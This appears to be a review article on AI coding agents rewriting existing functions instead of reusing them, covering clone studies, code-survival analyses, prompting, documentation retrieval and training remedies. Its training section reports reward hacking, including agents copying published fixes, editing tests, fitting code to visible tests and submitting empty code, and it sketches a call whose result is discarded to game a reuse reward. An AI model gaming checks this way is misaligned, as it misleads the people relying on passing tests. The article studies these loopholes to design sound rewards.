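Take the two phone functions from the review example, `normalise_phone` and the newer `tidy_phone`. Both keep the last ten digits of a number. For "(415) 555-0132 ext. 7" they return 1555501327, because the extension adds an eleventh digit at the end and pushes out the first. Suppose somebody notices the wrong number in the contact list, and a programmer repairs the older function:

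```python
def normalise_phone(raw):
    number = raw.lower().split("ext")[0]
    return re.sub(r"\D", "", number)[-10:]
```

The new line drops everything from "ext" onwards, so the contact list now shows 4155550132. The order export still calls `tidy_phone` and writes 1555501327. Its tests still pass because none of them includes an extension.

Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009), in *Do Code Clones Matter?*, looked for this kind of damage in five programs already in use. Three were C# programs at the insurer Munich Re, one was a 17-year-old Cobol system at a life insurer, and one was Sysiphus, an open-source Java program. A search tool picked out passages of at least ten statements (20 in Cobol) that matched except for a few edits. After the researchers removed false matches by hand, 724 groups of near-copies remained, about half of all clone groups. The programs' developers then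 judged whether each difference was intentional and, if not, whether it was a fault. Doubtful cases counted as intentional and harmless.

The developers assessed 641 of the groups, since they checked only a sample of the Cobol ones. The difference was unintended in 203 groups and a fault in 107 of those, which is about half of the unintended differences and one in six of the groups assessed. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data, 44 caused other behaviour that users could see, and 46, such as wasted computation, were invisible to users. In one Sysiphus example, one copy checked whether a value was missing before using it, and the other didn't.

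Juergens and colleagues report an unusually low rate of unintended differences for the Cobol system, 10%, and attribute it partly to the developers' habit of searching for duplicates whenever they change something. But they appear to have divided the 15 unintended cases by all 151 groups, although the developers rated only 68. Among those 68, the rate is 22%, much closer to the 29% to 37% in the other programs, so the habit seems to help less than they suggest.

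The researchers also didn't trace how each difference arose. Some may date from when the code was copied, so the 107 faults may not all be missed repairs. Nor did the researchers compare the results with what would have happened if the developers had shared one function. A bug in a shared function reaches every part of the program that calls it, and a change made for one caller can break another.

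Other researchers found less harm. In one study that Juergens and colleagues describe, only half of the clones in several open-source systems changed consistently, and few of the others became consistent later, which suggests that many copies didn't need to match. Another study found no systematic link between cloning and how easily code could be changed. Juergens and colleagues reply that you can't tell from change records whether someone forgot to update a copy or deliberately left it different. But in their own results, about two thirds of the differences were intentional or at least not clearly mistakes, which gives the sceptics some support.

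In *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults*, Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016) called the earlier results contradictory and examined three more Java systems, using bug records, change histories and interviews with three developers. They found faults in 17% of the near-copies, almost exactly the share found in 2009, but the copying didn't necessarily cause those faults. The effect on working time is even less certain. In *How Much is a Clone?*, Juergens and Deissenboeck (2010) acknowledged that nobody could yet quantify the extra maintenance, and proposed a model for estimating it.

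These studies cover copied code, but a model that overlooks an existing function usually writes different code that does the same thing. A copy inherits the original's bugs, and a developer who fixes a bug in one may forget to fix it in the other. A new version may not have those bugs, but it may have others that the original's maintainers fixed years ago. When the requirements change, both versions have to change, and the new one is harder to find than a copy would be.

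### How long agents' code lasts

Studies disagree on whether developers replace AI-written code sooner than code written by people, as they might if it were harder to maintain. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes one study in which people's lines lasted longer than those of every agent, another that found no clear difference, and a third in which some agents' code changed less often than people's.

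Rahman and colleagues analysed one set of lines of code in 88 ways to find out how much of this came from the methods. The set contains 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 GitHub projects, about half of them by agents. The code dates from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents are old by now. The researchers followed each line until the end of 2025.

They used a hazard ratio to compare how soon agents' lines and people's lines change. If 10 in every 1,000 human-written lines that are still unchanged change on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 8 in every 1,000 such agent-written lines do. A ratio below 1 therefore means that agents' lines last longer.

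One choice is how to track a line of code as its file changes. A simple program stores the line's number, say 40, and checks line 40 again later. If somebody has inserted two lines at the top of the file, line 40 now holds different text, and the program records a change that never happened. When Rahman checked a sample by hand, only 36% of the changes recorded this way were real. Tracking the line itself as it moved was right 99% of the time.

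Researchers also have to choose which files to include. Some pull requests contain third-party code or files generated by a tool, and replacing such a file changes thousands of lines at once. In this collection, 96% of the lines in such files came from people's pull requests, and most of those lines were in a single file. In the team's earlier analysis, 50% of human lines changed when these files were included, compared with 30% when they were left out, so including them made people's code look short-lived.

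Statistical uncertainty made the most difference. When a developer reformats a file of 5,000 lines, that is one decision. An analysis that treats every line as independent counts it as 5,000 pieces of evidence, and reports far too much confidence. Grouping the lines by project corrects for this. These are results for Devin, Cognition's coding agent:

| Lines | Treated as independent? | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Verdict on Devin's code |
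|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, followed by line number | No, grouped by project | 0.99 (0.74–1.33) | No clear difference |
| Same sample, each line followed as it moves | No, grouped by project | 1.29 (0.90–1.85) | No clear difference |
| All lines, followed as they move | Yes | 0.90 (0.88–0.91) | Lasts longer |
| All lines, followed as they move | No, grouped by project | 0.90 (0.43–1.89) | No clear difference |

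Some other combinations gave the opposite result. Fifteen of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's lines with human lines from all the projects found that Devin's changed sooner when every line was treated as independent. Only three did when lines were grouped by project, which is no more than chance would produce. None of the 22 analyses that compared code within the same project found a difference.

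The result was steadier for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code combined, with Copilot supplying the most lines. Their code lasted longer than human-written code more often than chance would explain, and almost no combination of choices reversed that.

Even a settled answer would reveal little about duplicated functions. In the phone example, the repair changes `normalise_phone` but not `tidy_phone`, so the forgotten function survives longer with its bug. Counting repairs is a more direct way to measure how hard code is to maintain. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Takerngsaksiri and others in which the odds that a pull request needed a fix in the same file within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, but those fixes could be for any kind of defect.

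### Twice the output, but no larger share of reverts

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell how much of it was due to AI.

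Developers reverted (undid) more changes than before, but reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. These results seem to be evidence against a sudden drop in quality, as He and colleagues argue.

But reverts are weak evidence about maintainability. Teams mostly revert a change when it breaks something soon after the merge. Nobody reverts `tidy_phone`, because it works when it is merged. If it exports a wrong number a year later, a programmer will probably write a small fix, which doesn't count as a revert. A revert also requires somebody to notice the problem, and people at this company were looking less closely. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. He et al. note that reverts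 don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability.

Less reassuringly, the researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. The extra fixes may have cleared a backlog of old bugs or repaired new AI-written code. The researchers had no access to the company's bug tracker, which might have shown which explanation was right.

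A more direct test is to have developers extend existing code and see how well they do. He et al. cite one such controlled experiment, in which developers did no worse when extending code that earlier developers had written with AI assistance. The experiment covered AI-assisted code in general, so it doesn't show whether functions that duplicate existing library ones made the work harder.

GitClear, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, has published some of the best-known figures on duplication. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), a report by its chief executive, covers 2,172 developer-weeks in late 2025. Regular AI users added 4.1 times as many copied lines as non-users, but their output was 4.2 times as high, so they copied about as much relative to their output. The difference in churn, meaning lines rewritten or deleted almost immediately, was much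 larger, at 87 lines a week for regular users and 9 for non-users.

Neither ratio measures the effect of AI. Harding points out that the heavy users were often senior engineers or worked at startups, and that regular users produced only about 25% more than they had a year earlier. Churn is also ambiguous, because it includes changes a developer makes to clean up a model's draft before anyone else sees it. A count of copied lines leaves out most Type-4 clones.

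### The case for writing it again

Many experienced engineers are wary of assuming that reuse is safer. Rob Pike, a co-designer of the Go programming language, summed up their view in the proverb "A little copying is better than a little dependency."

The usual example of the risk of relying on other people's code is left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package that added characters to the start of a text. In March 2016 its author withdrew it from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, and builds failed in thousands of projects. Many of their developers had never heard of left-pad because they used it only through other packages. Any of them could have written the 11 lines in a few minutes and avoided the problem.

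A dependency is also a security risk, because it runs somebody else's code with the program's own permissions. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* quotes figures from Black Duck, a company that sells security scanning. The average codebase in its 2026 report had 581 known vulnerabilities, up from 280 a year earlier. When researchers find a flaw in a popular package, they publish it, and everybody who uses the package gets a warning and usually a fix. A hand-written parser can have the same flaw without adding to the count of known vulnerabilities.

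Library updates can also force changes to the code that uses them. Anyone who called PyTorch's `torch.gels` has since had to follow two name changes to keep doing the same calculation. Libraries can also add unused code, since a program that needs one function from a large library still installs the rest, along with the packages that the library needs.

Sharing a function inside one project has a price too. Suppose the delivery firm that receives the order export asks for extensions, while the contact list must go on dropping them. A shared function would need an option:

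```python
normalise_phone(raw, keep_extension=True)
```

Adding one option to a shared function does no harm. But once five callers have each added one, the function is hard to follow, and a change made for one caller could break the other four. Two short functions that differ on purpose, such as separate ones for German and Austrian sales tax, may be easier to maintain.

Agents strengthen the argument, because much of a library's value is the work it saves, and that work now takes developers much less effort. The developer who builds small applications with AI instead of learning other people's libraries reasons the same way. If an agent can find and fix every version of a phone formatter in a project within a minute, a forgotten copy is less dangerous. Harding also writes that "AI lowers the cost of big changes".

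Sam Ruby's *Pencils Down, Notation Up* (2026) quotes a September 2026 post by David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Rails: "Rust is a good prompt compilation target for the moment". Heinemeier Hansson considers C++ an equally good target, and expects agents to move down to assembler soon and eventually to the lowest level of the machine. He is comparing an agent to a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Hardly anyone minds if a compiler's output is repetitive, because people don't maintain that output. If they also stop maintaining the Rust code and change the prompt instead, repetition in the Rust code may not matter to them either.

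The argument that code is easy to rewrite covers any kind of code, but the risks of outside packages don't apply to most examples of missed reuse. `Counter`, the Rails features and the functions in RepoReuse were already available, so calling them adds no package and no new supplier to trust. Of the larger cases, only the wiki bot required a choice between new packages and new code. Even left-pad's users now have a better option than a package or new code, because JavaScript has included the function since 2017 (`"7".padStart(3, "0")` gives "007").

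### Agents have to read the code too

Sam Ruby, who develops a compiler for Rails applications, agrees that agents will write most code but thinks its form will still matter. An agent has to read a program before changing it, and it reads in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. More tokens cost more money, and a model can process only a limited number at once.

To show the difference, Sam Ruby compiled Campfire, a chat application written in Rails, into the low-level language C:

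| | Campfire in Rails | Campfire in C |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 60,000 tokens | About 4 million tokens |
| Lines that mention `boosts` | 20 | 1,220 |
| Lines that mention `involvement` | 28 | 593 |

The sizes aren't directly comparable, because the C version includes the compiled framework and the Rails figure covers only the application. The word counts are a fairer comparison, since `boosts` doesn't appear in the framework. Much of that C comes from one declaration in the Rails code, `has_many :boosts`, which links one kind of record to another. To change that relationship in C, an agent would first have to infer the original declaration from hundreds of lines.

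Still, this comparison is extreme. A compiler writes out every step for the machine, and no agent asked for a chat application would produce 4 million tokens of C. The overlong patches in LoopsBench show the excess more realistically. In SlopCodeBench, program length was only weakly linked to later failures.

Sam Ruby has a stronger argument against keeping only the prompt. The same prompt can produce a different program each time, and somebody has to check each one again. To prevent that, the prompt would have to state every rule and every relationship between records exactly, which would effectively make it a program in its own language. Rails already provides such a language, and models have been trained on a great deal of it. Software kept as Rails source can also be fast. According to Sam Ruby's measurements, the compiled version of Campfire handles seven to eight times as many requests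 as the ordinary version and uses 92% less memory.

Some evidence suggests that agents make more mistakes in poorly structured code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) argues that good code is a precondition for using AI safely. In its experiment, as summarised in *Your AI Agent Has a Code Quality Problem*, six models restructured 5,000 Python files and broke clean, well-organised files 15% to 30% less often than messy ones. The measure of cleanliness is CodeScene's, and the company sells it as part of a product. CodeScene's *AI Ready Code* warns that the harm would be far greater in much worse code, but this is an extrapolation because the experiment left such code out. Messy files may also do more complicated jobs, and the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of duplicated functions.

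### When is a rewrite justified?

A programmer or reviewer can first check whether the standard library, an installed package or the project itself already has a function for the task. If so, writing a new one is justified only when the existing function doesn't do what is needed. For example, it might put tied items in the wrong order, have a bug that the programmer can't fix, or return a finished table when the new code needs numbers. Being quicker to write isn't a good enough reason, because someone will have to read and maintain the new code.

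If using the existing code means adding a package, the difficulty of the job matters more. Padding a number takes a few lines, and a reviewer can check all of them. A new wikitext parser will probably get some cases wrong, and the project's maintainers will have to find each mistake themselves.

It also helps to imagine that somebody changes one version next year, and to ask whether the other would have to change too. If so, the two versions express the same rule, and it should usually be in one place. Applied to some of the cases so far, the test gives these answers:

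| Case | Does reuse add a package? | Would both have to change together? | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tidy_phone` and `normalise_phone` | No | Yes, unless the export needs its own format | Call `normalise_phone` |
| German and Austrian sales tax | No | No, each country sets its own rules | Keep two functions |
| Reading wikitext | Yes | Yes, whenever the notation changes | Install the parser |
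| A cache for a small project | Yes, and a server to run | Rarely | Write a simple cache |

Sometimes two versions of the same rule have to stay, for instance because two teams release their programs separately. The programmer can then add a comment that names the other version, and a test that compares them:

```python
def test_phone_functions_agree():
    for raw in ["(415) 555-0132", "(415) 555-0132 ext. 7"]:
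        assert tidy_phone(raw) == normalise_phone(raw)
```

The test runs both functions on the same inputs and fails if the results differ. It would have passed before the repair to `normalise_phone`, because both functions returned the same wrong number. Right after the repair, it would have failed on the second input, and the programmer would have learned about `tidy_phone`.

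## What makes models use existing code more often?

So far, models have reused more code when somebody showed them what already existed. In the RepoReuse experiment by Ma and colleagues, a list of earlier functions and a reminder to use them more than doubled the share that the agent called. GPT-5.6 Luna also used more of Rails's built-in features when it had the manual. Each result comes from a single model. Researchers have tested most other remedies by counting linter warnings or passed tests, neither of which measures reuse.

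### Many gains disappear at equal cost

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to make AI-written code more readable, faster or more secure, then re-tested many of the techniques on the same models and tasks.

Many of these techniques call the model several times. With self-criticism, for example, the model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. Any gain over a single answer may come from the extra calls, so Kadam gave the plain method extra calls too. In this version, called "best of four", the model writes four separate answers. A program discards those that fail the task's example tests, then keeps the one with the fewest and least serious warnings from three checking tools.

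The table shows results for two of the four main models. Warnings are maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines. The score is a grade from 1 to 5 given by Claude Opus 5.5, which graded its own code in the first pair of columns.

| Technique | Opus 5.5: warnings | Opus 5.5: score | Gemma 4 31B: warnings | Gemma 4 31B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, one call | 21.4 | 4.30 | 26.5 | 3.74 |
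| Instruction to write good code | 20.0 | 4.42 | 24.7 | 4.03 |
| Plan first | 18.7 | 4.59 | 23.6 | 4.03 |
| Self-criticism | 20.5 | 4.31 | 24.6 | 4.21 |
| Separate reviewer | 17.8 | 4.47 | 23.1 | 4.16 |
| Retrieved style guides and examples | 17.3 | 4.52 | 20.1 | 4.16 |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 4.73 | 19.2 | 4.48 |
| Linter feedback | 7.8 | 4.53 | 10.2 | 3.94 |

Every technique produced fewer warnings than a single answer, but only linter feedback did better than taking the best of four answers. The rows for the instruction, the plan and the retrieved texts also show results for the best of four answers, so adding an instruction to write good code resulted in more warnings than omitting it. With only one call, the instruction increased warnings on all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines.

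In each round of linter feedback, linters check the code, the model receives up to three of their findings, and the program keeps the model's revision if the example tests still pass and the number of findings falls. This left half as many warnings as best of four, but Opus 5.5 gave the resulting code lower scores than best of four on all four models. Human ratings of every technique were within 0.19 points of best of four, which is less than the margin of error. The only clear gain is fewer warnings, which is useful to a team that blocks changes that trigger warnings but isn't evidence that people will find the code easier to read.

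Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. By a rough count, 51 did better than taking a single answer from the model. Only one clearly beat best-of-several sampling on the main measure, and with so many comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result.

Some techniques also reduce correctness. On contest problems published after the models' training, none of the techniques clearly changed the pass rate. But on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in real projects, Opus 5.5 solved 75% in a single run and only 66% to 68% with planning, self-criticism, linter feedback or retrieval, even though these techniques used extra runs.

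These rankings may not hold for code reuse, because most linters miss duplicates such as `tidy_phone` from the review example. Also, the retrieved texts were style guides and secure code samples, which didn't cover a project's own helpers.

### Before writing: asking for better code

Earlier tests of quality instructions gave mixed results. *Code Quality of Open-Source LLM* (Dong, 2025) tested five kinds of prompt on three small open models, including Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Simple instructions about quality reduced the density of code smells, which are signs of poor structure, by 7% to 15%. Repeated self-criticism made the code worse. In one case, the model used a constant called `SPEC_VERSION_V1` to make a program look more modular but never defined it.

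The wording of a request for quality can matter as much as the request itself. *RobuNFR* (Lin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with requests for readable, fast or well-designed code, each worded in ten different ways. The pass rate fell by up to 39% compared with prompts that asked only for working code. On one counting problem, GPT-3.5 used a wrong formula when told to "Optimize for performance" and the right one when told to "Keep performance in mind". These models are obsolete, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording, but Kadam's results for Opus 5.5 give no reason to expect a general request for quality to help much.

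### Before writing: giving the model the documentation

A model can use current documentation to call functions that changed after its training. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, built a system for this and tested it on 300 Python tasks that use fast-changing frameworks such as LangChain, which programmers use to build applications around language models. It works in six steps:

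1. A language model reads the task and lists the outside libraries it needs, with the relevant modules and their purpose.
2. A program searches the web for the official documentation and extracts import lines and short examples.
3. The model removes duplicates and anything unrelated to the task.
4. The model writes the program, under instructions to follow the import lines and examples it has received.
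5. A program compiles the code without running it, and installs any missing packages.
6. The model compares the code with the task and the documentation, and sends corrections back to step 4.

The last three steps repeat until the code passes or reaches a limit. The filtering in step 3 keeps the prompt short. A typical correction concerns a component that has moved:

```python
from langchain.chat_models import ChatOpenAI    # old location
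from langchain_openai import ChatOpenAI         # current location
```

The researchers compared the system with a plain request for code:

| Model | Library errors, plain request | Library errors, system | Files counted as correct, plain request | Files counted as correct, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 168 | 104 | 81% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 196 | 114 | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3 | 212 | 122 | 67% | 82% |
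| Mistral | 302 | 137 | 64% | 78% |
| Llama 3 | 339 | 176 | 61% | 77% |

The documentation search accounts for most of the improvement. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system made 82 fewer errors than a plain request. Removing only the documentation search brought back 63 of those errors.

A file counted as correct if it compiled and met the library requirements, whether or not it worked as intended. The plain request got only one attempt, while the system made several calls for each answer and usually needed about two rounds of correction. Majdoub and colleagues don't compare the system with several plain attempts at the same cost, a comparison that removed many of the gains in Kadam's test.

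The choice of which errors to count matters more for missed reuse. The researchers counted wrong, missing, invented, outdated and unused imports. A program that rebuilds a LangChain component by hand doesn't need to import it, so it has none of these errors. The first step also leaves out Python's standard library, so the system would never look up `Counter`. The Rails experiment with Luna is better evidence that documentation increases the use of existing features, because it measured whether the model used them.

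### Before writing: project instruction files

Many projects keep instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session. The file typically describes the project's layout, test commands and conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether these files help, reports that more than 60,000 public projects have one.

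One study ran four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects. Files written by a model lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, though both differences could be due to chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised the share by 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance, and Sonnet 4.5's average cost per task rose from $1.15 to $1.30 with these files.

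The agents followed the instructions, so they explored and tested more, which helps explain the cost. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what an agent needs and can't find in the project's ordinary introduction, such as an unusual convention.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect of context files on correctness, in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. But the experiment used only 17 tasks, so it would have missed even a 30-point difference 43% of the time. One project's file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with it. This result is based on a handful of tasks, and Khatri looked for it only after seeing the data, but it suggests that a specific sentence can change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds.

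Reuse is a matter of how an agent works, so the missing gain in pass rates doesn't count against using these files for it. An invented file for the online shop might contain:

```text
Phone numbers: call normalise_phone() in contacts/format.py.
Prices: call format_price() in money.py.
Before adding a helper, search for an existing one and report what you found.
```

The first two lines resemble the list that worked in RepoReuse, but that list was more detailed and covered only the agent's own code. Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Khatri measured whether such lines increase reuse. Somebody also has to keep them up to date, because an agent that reads an old name may waste time looking for a function that has moved.

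### While writing: searching for an existing function

The third line of that file instructs the agent to look for existing code before writing its own. This is probably the most obvious remedy, but none of the studies here compares the same agent with and without such an instruction. The closest evidence is from RepoReuse, where agents had a general instruction to reuse existing modules and still missed many of them.

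A tool can search the project for relevant functions and add them to the prompt, rather than relying on the model to search. Kadam describes one such system, A3-CodGen. Without the retrieved functions, GPT-3.5 reused none of the project's functions and wrote redundant new ones. But on CodeRAG-Bench, a benchmark for code retrieval, models sometimes created duplicates by copying the retrieved functions into their answers, or overwrote the function they were supposed to complete.

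A stricter request might work better than a general one. Before writing a new function, the agent could be required to name the closest existing one and explain why it isn't calling it. A reviewer could then check that explanation instead of searching the whole project. The RepoReuse agents rewrote functions they had already read, so only requiring agents to open more files would miss part of the problem. The stricter request is also untested, and an agent can easily make up a plausible excuse.

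### After writing: turning a loop into an idiom

Tools can repair some hand-written code automatically. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Refactoring to Pythonic Idioms*, give this example:

```python
new_cols = []
for col in old_cols:
    new_cols.append(col + postfix)
```

```python
new_cols = [col + postfix for col in old_cols]
```

The loop starts with an empty list and adds one item at a time. The second version is a list comprehension, which builds the whole list in one expression. To find such loops, a checker applies a rule to the tree of the program's parts:

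1. Find an assignment and a `for` loop.
2. Check that the loop calls `append`.
3. Check that it appends to the variable from the assignment.

The tool rewrites the loop by moving the expression from `append` to the start of the square brackets and adding the loop's first line after it, without the colon.

Some loops pass all three checks but still can't be rewritten this way. For example, a loop might use `if col not in new_cols` to skip repeated names. A comprehension can't do this check because `new_cols` isn't assigned until the list is complete. An older rule-based tool made a subtler error when it replaced `a[-1], a[0]`, the last and first items of a list, with the slice `a[-1:1]`, which is empty for any list of two or more items.

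Zhang and colleagues therefore combined rules with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 wrote small programs to find code that an idiom might replace, and the researchers checked those programs. For each match, GPT-3.5 then either rewrote a simplified form of the code or rejected it, and another program put the original expressions back. On 4,678 rewrites covering nine idioms, the combination found more than 90% of the cases for eight idioms and 87.8% for the ninth. Rules alone found fewer cases for every idiom.

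A correct rewrite is not always a better one. Here is a condition from their paper, before and after:

```python
args.save_steps > 0 and global_step % args.save_steps == 0
args.save_steps > 0 == global_step % args.save_steps
```

Both lines check that `save_steps` is positive and that `global_step` is a multiple of it. Python allows chained comparisons, so the second line is valid and slightly shorter, but most readers will find the first easier to read.

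Later tools divide the work in similar ways. Ruff, a current Python linter, has a rule for the `append` loop, and in Kadam's linter feedback the tools find the problem and the model fixes it. Agents can also restructure larger pieces of code, but with more risk. Kadam mentions SWE-Refactor, where a Codex agent completed 39.4% of the compound changes to Java code, and SWE-NFI, where at most 70% of agents' valid improvements preserved the program's behaviour. Open-ended requests to improve code can also do harm. In another experiment in the review, GPT-4o repeatedly "improved" ten secure programs, and after five rounds critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%.

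### Why a style rule misses `tidy_phone`

The rule for `append` works because all such loops have the same few parts. `tidy_phone` and `normalise_phone` have little in common except `[-10:]` at the end, so a rule that caught the duplicate would need to describe what `normalise_phone` does. A team can write such a rule for its own helper, but only after somebody has noticed the problem.

A tool could instead compare each new function with all the old ones. But no program can decide for every pair of functions whether they always return the same result, and near matches are easy to mistake for exact ones. Even these two functions differ, because Python's `isdigit` accepts the superscript ², while `re.sub(r"\D", "", raw)` removes it. If somebody copies a phone number from a web page along with that footnote mark, `tidy_phone` keeps the mark and drops the first digit of the number.

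A similarity search, like the one used for the crewAI redundancy score, can still produce a short list of candidates. Running both functions on a few edge cases will rule out many false matches, and a person can judge the rest.

### In training: rewarding more than passing tests

Training a model could reduce the repair each answer needs. Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models by reinforcement learning with a reward for code that passed its tests and raised no warnings. When the trained and untrained models both used best of four, training reduced warnings from 19.2 to 12.9 per 1,000 lines for the 31B model and from 20.7 to 14.0 for the 26B model. The grader's scores rose by only 0.03 and 0.17 points, and human raters saw no clear difference. Neither model clearly lost correctness on the new contest problems. A training run took between several hours and a few days, but using the trained model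 requires no extra calls.

The reward needs to cover both tests and code quality. REAL, a 2025 training method that also combines tests with program analysis, grew out of a failed experiment that rewarded quality alone. According to Kadam's review, the model learned to submit empty code or comments, in which the checker could find no faults. Requiring the code to pass tests prevents this, but agents can exploit tests too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by MiMo's developers, describes agents that downloaded a project's published fix during training and built their patch from it. In response, the developers prepared the training environments, screened them for loopholes and audited runs throughout training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes other shortcuts, such as changing the tests or fitting the code to the tests that the agent can see.

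A reward for reuse would have loopholes too. Suppose training rewards any patch that passes the tests and calls `format_price`. A model could learn to write this:

```python
format_price(order.total, order.currency)
line = f"Total: {symbol}{order.total:,.2f}"
```

The first line calls the function and discards the result, and the second still formats the price by hand. An occasional patch like this would do little harm in a benchmark, but training on the reward could make such patches common. A language model that grades the whole patch should detect the discarded result, but added comments and new variable names can also affect its grade, so the trained model might learn to add those instead of reusing code. The usual precaution is to evaluate the trained model with a measure that wasn't part of its reward, ideally people's opinions of the code.

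None of these experiments rewarded a model for calling existing functions. Training can evidently change the habits that a checker counts, so a well-designed reward for reuse could plausibly work, but the results for warnings don't show that it would.

### A review procedure

A team that wants fewer duplicates can combine the better-supported remedies with some checks that cost little:

| Step | Has anyone tested it? |
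|---|---|
| 1. Give the agent the relevant documentation and a list of likely helpers, and tell it to use them | Partly: a list with a reminder and a framework manual each increased reuse in one model |
| 2. Make the agent search the project, the standard library and installed packages, then name the closest match and say why it doesn't fit | Untested |
| 3. Run the tests and linters, and accept automatic rewrites only if the tests still pass | Tested for reducing warnings, not for increasing reuse |
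| 4. Search the project for each new function's subject, such as "phone", in a fresh session or by hand | Untested |
| 5. Run the new function and any match on awkward inputs, such as ties, empty values and odd characters | Untested as a way to review duplicates |
| 6. Have a person choose which function to keep, and record the reason if both stay | Untested |

For the phone example, step 4 would find `normalise_phone`, and step 5 could reveal the difference in how the code handles the superscript. The reviewer would then ask for the order export to call `normalise_phone`, which handles the superscript better. For a three-line change that adds no function, steps 1 and 3 are probably enough.
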